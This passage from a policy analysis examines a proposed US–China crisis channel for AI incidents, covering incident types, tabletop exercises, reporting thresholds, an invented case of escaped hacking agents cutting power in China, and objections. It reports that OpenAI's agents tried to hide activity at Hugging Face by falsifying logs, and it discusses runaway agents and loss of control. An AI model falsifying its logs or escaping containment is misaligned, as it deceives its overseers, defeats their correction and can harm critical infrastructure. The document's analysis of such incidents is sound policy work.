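| The same attack, blamed on one government | Disputed | High | Hours | Retaliation |
| Runaway agents from one country's laboratory | Clear once the laboratory admits it | Mostly one-sided | Minutes to hours | Cooperation if the admission comes quickly |
| Theft of model weights | Often unclear | One-sided at first | Hours, and irreversible | Mutual suspicion, unless the thieves are plainly criminals |
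| Military AI accident | The weapon's owner is obvious, the intent is not | One-sided | Minutes | Retaliation |

The second and third rows describe the same attack. Suppose hackers use an AI agent to shut down hospitals in Shanghai and Chicago. If both governments accept that criminals did it, police in each country will have evidence that police in the other need. If Washington announces that Chinese intelligence hired the criminals, Beijing will deny it and probably stop sharing evidence, even though the damage to the hospitals is the same. Both versions would be classified the same way under Gomez and colleagues' criteria.

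A contagious disease would give both countries the strongest common interest, whoever released it. But the quarrel over the origin of COVID-19 suggests that an unexplained outbreak could divide them. Cooperation would be much more likely if a group claimed the attack or the police caught its members. The two countries could still disagree about how to prevent another attack. If the attackers had used a Chinese open-weight model, American officials would probably demand limits on such models and Beijing would resist. Common rules for checking orders for synthetic DNA would be easier to agree on.

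Theft of model weights is awkward to report because a warning would let a rival know that a powerful model has been stolen. The rival's intelligence service might then try to get a copy before the police recover it. Warning Beijing would make sense mainly if criminals were about to use the model against both countries. China would also have fewer thefts to report, since most of its leading models are open-weight.

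An incident involving runaway AI agents could help or harm cooperation. It would look like an attack until someone explained it, and the explanation would have to come from a company with good reasons to keep quiet. After a military accident, an explanation may come quickly but not be believed. If a drone sinks a patrol boat, its owner can hardly deny owning it, but the other side will want to know why it should believe the sinking was an accident.

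### What exercises have found

The published exercise closest to this problem is a role-play in unofficial US–China talks on AI, which an official described to DefenseScoop (2024). In it, an error in an algorithm caused one fictional country's weapon to hit another's aircraft and kill the pilot. The participants quickly saw that if this happened between countries with relations as tense as those between the United States and China, "nobody's going to believe either side". Each would assume that the other had acted deliberately, unless people had already worked hard on safety standards and on making the technology transparent.

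This is one person's recollection, with no count of the participants or record of what they did. But it fits the reaction to the 1999 embassy bombing, when many Chinese people did not believe an American explanation that was true, or at least sincere. It also suggests that a phone line would not be enough, and that each side would need to know something beforehand about how the other's systems can fail.

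Most other exercises have had players from only one side. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes one that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 for members of two congressional committees. The players had to decide how to respond to AI-backed attacks on transport during a crisis over Taiwan, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The Hoover Institution (2023) ran a more general US–China simulation with a similar background, in which Chinese ships shadowed an American carrier group. A confrontation over Taiwan is the hardest setting in which to persuade anyone that an AI system malfunctioned.

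RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise used a less specific enemy. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response to a massive cyberattack. RAND ran the same scenario four times with different people, which helps separate the effect of the scenario from that of the participants' personalities. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used a similar method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Responding to the Unknown*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describes a scenario that began with a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference then appeared, so participants had to consider that the apparent accident might be sabotage.

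These exercises can help one country's officials prepare, but they can't show whether a call to Beijing would work, because no participant can speak for the Chinese government. No published exercise appears to have had American and Chinese officials talk to each other over a hotline about an AI incident. A useful exercise would give both teams the same accident twice, once with a hotline and once without, and compare what each team believed.

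### The channel that researchers propose

The two governments' one-sentence agreement in September 2026 left the design of their channel open. The most developed published proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. Two of its researchers, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, wrote one of them after the May summit and called it provisional.

Their channel would carry only technical facts about urgent incidents, not arguments over blame, traded intelligence or general discussion of AI policy. It would be voluntary, so neither government would take on an enforceable duty or gain an advantage over the other. Only the United States and China would take part, because more countries would bring more agendas. Civilian agencies would run it, since military contacts are often the first that Beijing cuts. Officials would use it regularly between emergencies,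 so that the people at each end would know each other and notice if the line stopped working.

Three tiers would govern when and how officials use the channel. Elmgren and Koh base them on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, explains the same terms. Information sharing is a continuing two-way exchange of safety knowledge. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Incident response deals with the event itself. Between two governments, the tiers would be routine exchanges, notices of specific incidents, and urgent contact while an incident is under way.

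Elmgren and Koh think the existing lines are too slow and that the people who answer them do not know enough about AI. The two governments also have no shared definitions or procedures for an AI incident, and Beijing has left the lines unanswered in past crises. A new line would fix the delays and lack of expertise fairly easily, but the governments would have to negotiate the definitions and procedures. Beijing's failure to answer is a political problem, and keeping the channel civilian and using it often may reduce that problem without removing it.

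The hardest part of designing the hotline is deciding which incidents it should cover. Elmgren and Koh would include misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and accidental cross-border effects. They would use other mechanisms for clearly hostile incidents that have been attributed to a state. This excludes the attack blamed on a government, and the military accident would be a poor fit for a civilian line. Of the six hypothetical incidents, these two are the most likely to lead to retaliation.

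In the first hours, however, officials may not know which kind of incident they face. A blackout could look the same to an engineer at a power company whether criminals, runaway AI agents or a foreign army caused it. The two governments would therefore have to use the hotline before they knew who was responsible, and agree not to treat a question asked over it as an accusation.

A later IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, goes further and proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world. The proposal covers more of the dangerous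 cases, but Beijing could suspend the military parts more easily.

Their model is the two militaries' talks on safety at sea under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. Those talks have lasted but were slow to produce detailed rules.

### Who would answer the call

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the hotline, with CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, supplying the expertise. The State Department already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, created in the 1980s to exchange notices with Moscow, and CAISI has testing agreements with the main American labs. The Chinese Foreign Ministry would be the State Department's natural counterpart, with support from the internet regulator, the CAC. The CAC could instead take the lead, which would put technical staff closer to the hotline.

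This arrangement resembles that of the 2024 Geneva talks, where the CAC was one of several supporting agencies on the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs. The trade officials who took over in 2026 would need to reach specialists elsewhere at any hour. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities have most of the knowledge while governments make the decisions. The suggested first step is simply for each agency concerned to name an emergency contact.

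Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, supports exchanging incident reports but says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". Beijing would therefore probably refuse to sign a list of reportable incidents drawn up by the US alone, even if Chinese specialists thought the list sensible.

### What counts as an incident

Existing proposals set very different thresholds.

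| Source | What would trigger a notice | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | None fixed |
| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Death of or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or critical infrastructure disrupted for over an hour | 48 hours |
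| GCSP | Stolen weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, significant loss of control and similar events | About 72 hours |

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* usefully gives precise numbers, but its financial threshold is $200,000, compared with $1 billion in California's law. Frauds and computer failures involving AI could easily exceed $200,000, and officials who received dozens of notices a week might overlook an urgent one. Reports under the proposed system would be voluntary and confidential, and nobody would face punishment for making one.

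*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) instead lists types of event that companies would report to their own authorities. Most of these events count whether or not anyone has died, so the list avoids the delay that Gomez and colleagues criticise.

Elmgren and Koh's definition is the narrowest. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably not have met it, because it endangered nobody's life and required no large-scale response. Yet Paul Triolo, the consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A compromise would be to report minor break-ins through the routine exchanges and keep the urgent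 line for danger to people or essential services.

A government can pass on only the incidents it knows about, whatever the threshold. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include"), argue that this is the more urgent problem. No federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and two bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The companies' agreement with the White House commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them by any deadline. CAISI, now renamed to include the word "superintelligence", has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.

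China has stronger formal rules. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. But Lee and Hedlin note that China has no specialised agency like CAISI and divides supervision among several ministries. A ministry that received a report might not pass it on.

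### An accident, hour by hour

The following case and its timings are invented, except for the 48 hours' notice that the Defense Telephone Link requires. An American laboratory is testing how well its AI agents can hack. Its staff think the test network is sealed, but they have connected it to the internet by mistake. The agents get into the computers of a Chinese electricity company.

| Hour | Without a channel | With a working channel |
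|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents enter the network; neither government knows | The same |
| 6 | Part of a city loses power; Beijing suspects an attack | The same |
| 8 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented American servers and suspect Washington | They find the same servers, and Beijing asks its American contact about runaway agents |
| 12 | The laboratory has noticed nothing | US officials have called the main laboratories; one finds its agents and stops them |
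| 14 | Chinese officials discuss how to retaliate | Washington sends a first notice |
| 24 | The laboratory notices and stops its agents | Chinese engineers confirm that the traffic ended when Washington said it had |
| 30 | The laboratory tells US officials, who request a call on the defence link | Washington sends a fuller account |
| 78 | The call can take place, if Beijing accepts it | The two sides are discussing repairs |

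The biggest difference comes at hour 8, when Beijing, the side under attack, asks a question. In this case the victim is the first to know that something is wrong, whereas people usually imagine a hotline as a way for the guilty side to explain itself. Beijing's question gives American officials a reason to call the laboratories, and the agents stop 12 hours sooner. To get that help, Beijing has to admit that a foreign program has reached its power grid.

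Washington must know which model was involved and whether every copy has stopped. It must also rule out a hijacking of the agents by someone outside the laboratory. The laboratory's own records may be misleading. According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity at Hugging Face by falsifying logs. Beijing must know whether the intruders are still in the network and which other systems they have reached.

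The first notice should therefore be short and state what is uncertain. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* suggests that a notice cover the model, the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its effects and the next steps. In this case Washington could say that a private laboratory's test had caused the intrusion, that the laboratory had stopped all the agents it knew of, and that Washington would report again in four hours. It should also list the stolen passwords and the machines the agents had entered, so that Chinese engineers could shut the agents out. Saying "the danger is over" at hour 14 would be a mistake, because if even one agent had survived, Beijing would have no reason to trust the next message.

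Beijing still has to decide whether to believe the notice, since an American intelligence agency caught inside a Chinese power grid might tell the same story. Some parts are easy to check, such as when the traffic stopped. The notice is more convincing if Washington also identifies a compromised machine that Chinese investigators had missed, or the software flaw the agents used to get in, because a spy would want to keep that access. Earlier routine exchanges would help too, because Chinese specialists would already know how such tests can go wrong.

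Without a dedicated channel, Washington could still call the embassy, use the leaders' hotline or ask Treasury Secretary Bessent to call Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Any of these might work, but someone would have to find the right technical staff on both sides during the emergency and persuade them to speak frankly to people they had never met.

The timings in the right-hand column are optimistic. OpenAI publicly identified its agents twelve days after they first entered Hugging Face's systems. If the laboratory in this case took as long, and US officials did not know whom to call, the American contact could truthfully tell Beijing for more than a week that Washington knew nothing about the blackout. Once the truth came out, that answer might do more harm than silence would have. Better monitoring inside the laboratories would shorten the delay more than any hotline would.

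If the agents instead came from a Chinese laboratory and entered an American power grid, the CAC would have to find the source. The CAC has more legal power over Chinese companies than CAISI has over American ones. But a Chinese open-weight model could be running anywhere, and its developer could not find or stop every copy.

### Objections to the channel

The notice in the blackout case is believable because it reveals valuable details, but revealing them is also the main danger of sending it. A description of how the agents got in could help Chinese hackers attack American companies that use the same software. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Officials could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by sending only what the victim needs to stop the damage and telling the software's maker at the same time. The National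 Security Agency might also object to revealing a flaw it was using itself.

A second worry is false reassurance. A government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident and use the channel to delay a response. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the superpowers' hotline carried assurances that turned out to be wrong. A channel for technical facts offers some protection, since engineers can check many of the claims and a lie would ruin the channel for later use. But a government planning a major attack might accept that loss, so the side receiving a notice should keep defending its systems in case the notice is false.

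Washington also fears that Beijing will ask for something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh reply that neither government will bargain over a channel that both believe they need. They see signs of this in the American reaction to Mythos and in China's emergency planning. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because the two countries would need the channel for different reasons. American labs have the most capable agents, so China has more reason to worry about accidents involving them. The United States has more reason to worry about attackers using Chinese open-weight models. Each side would mainly want notices about the other's technology, which could lead to a fair exchange or a long argument over what the channel covers.

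A voluntary channel also lets either government ignore a call. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told The Straits Times that the mechanism would be easy to set up and that the question was whether the two sides would use it well. A legal duty to answer might not help much, since no court could enforce it during a crisis and Beijing would be less likely to sign. Written notices would avoid part of the problem, because a Chinese engineer could use a list of stolen passwords, for example, even if no Chinese official replied.

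Regular use of the channel would make a missing reply easier to interpret. If technical staff exchanged a test message every week, officials would notice a fault within days and could look for another way to communicate before an emergency. Neither government has announced a test of the channel they agreed on in September.
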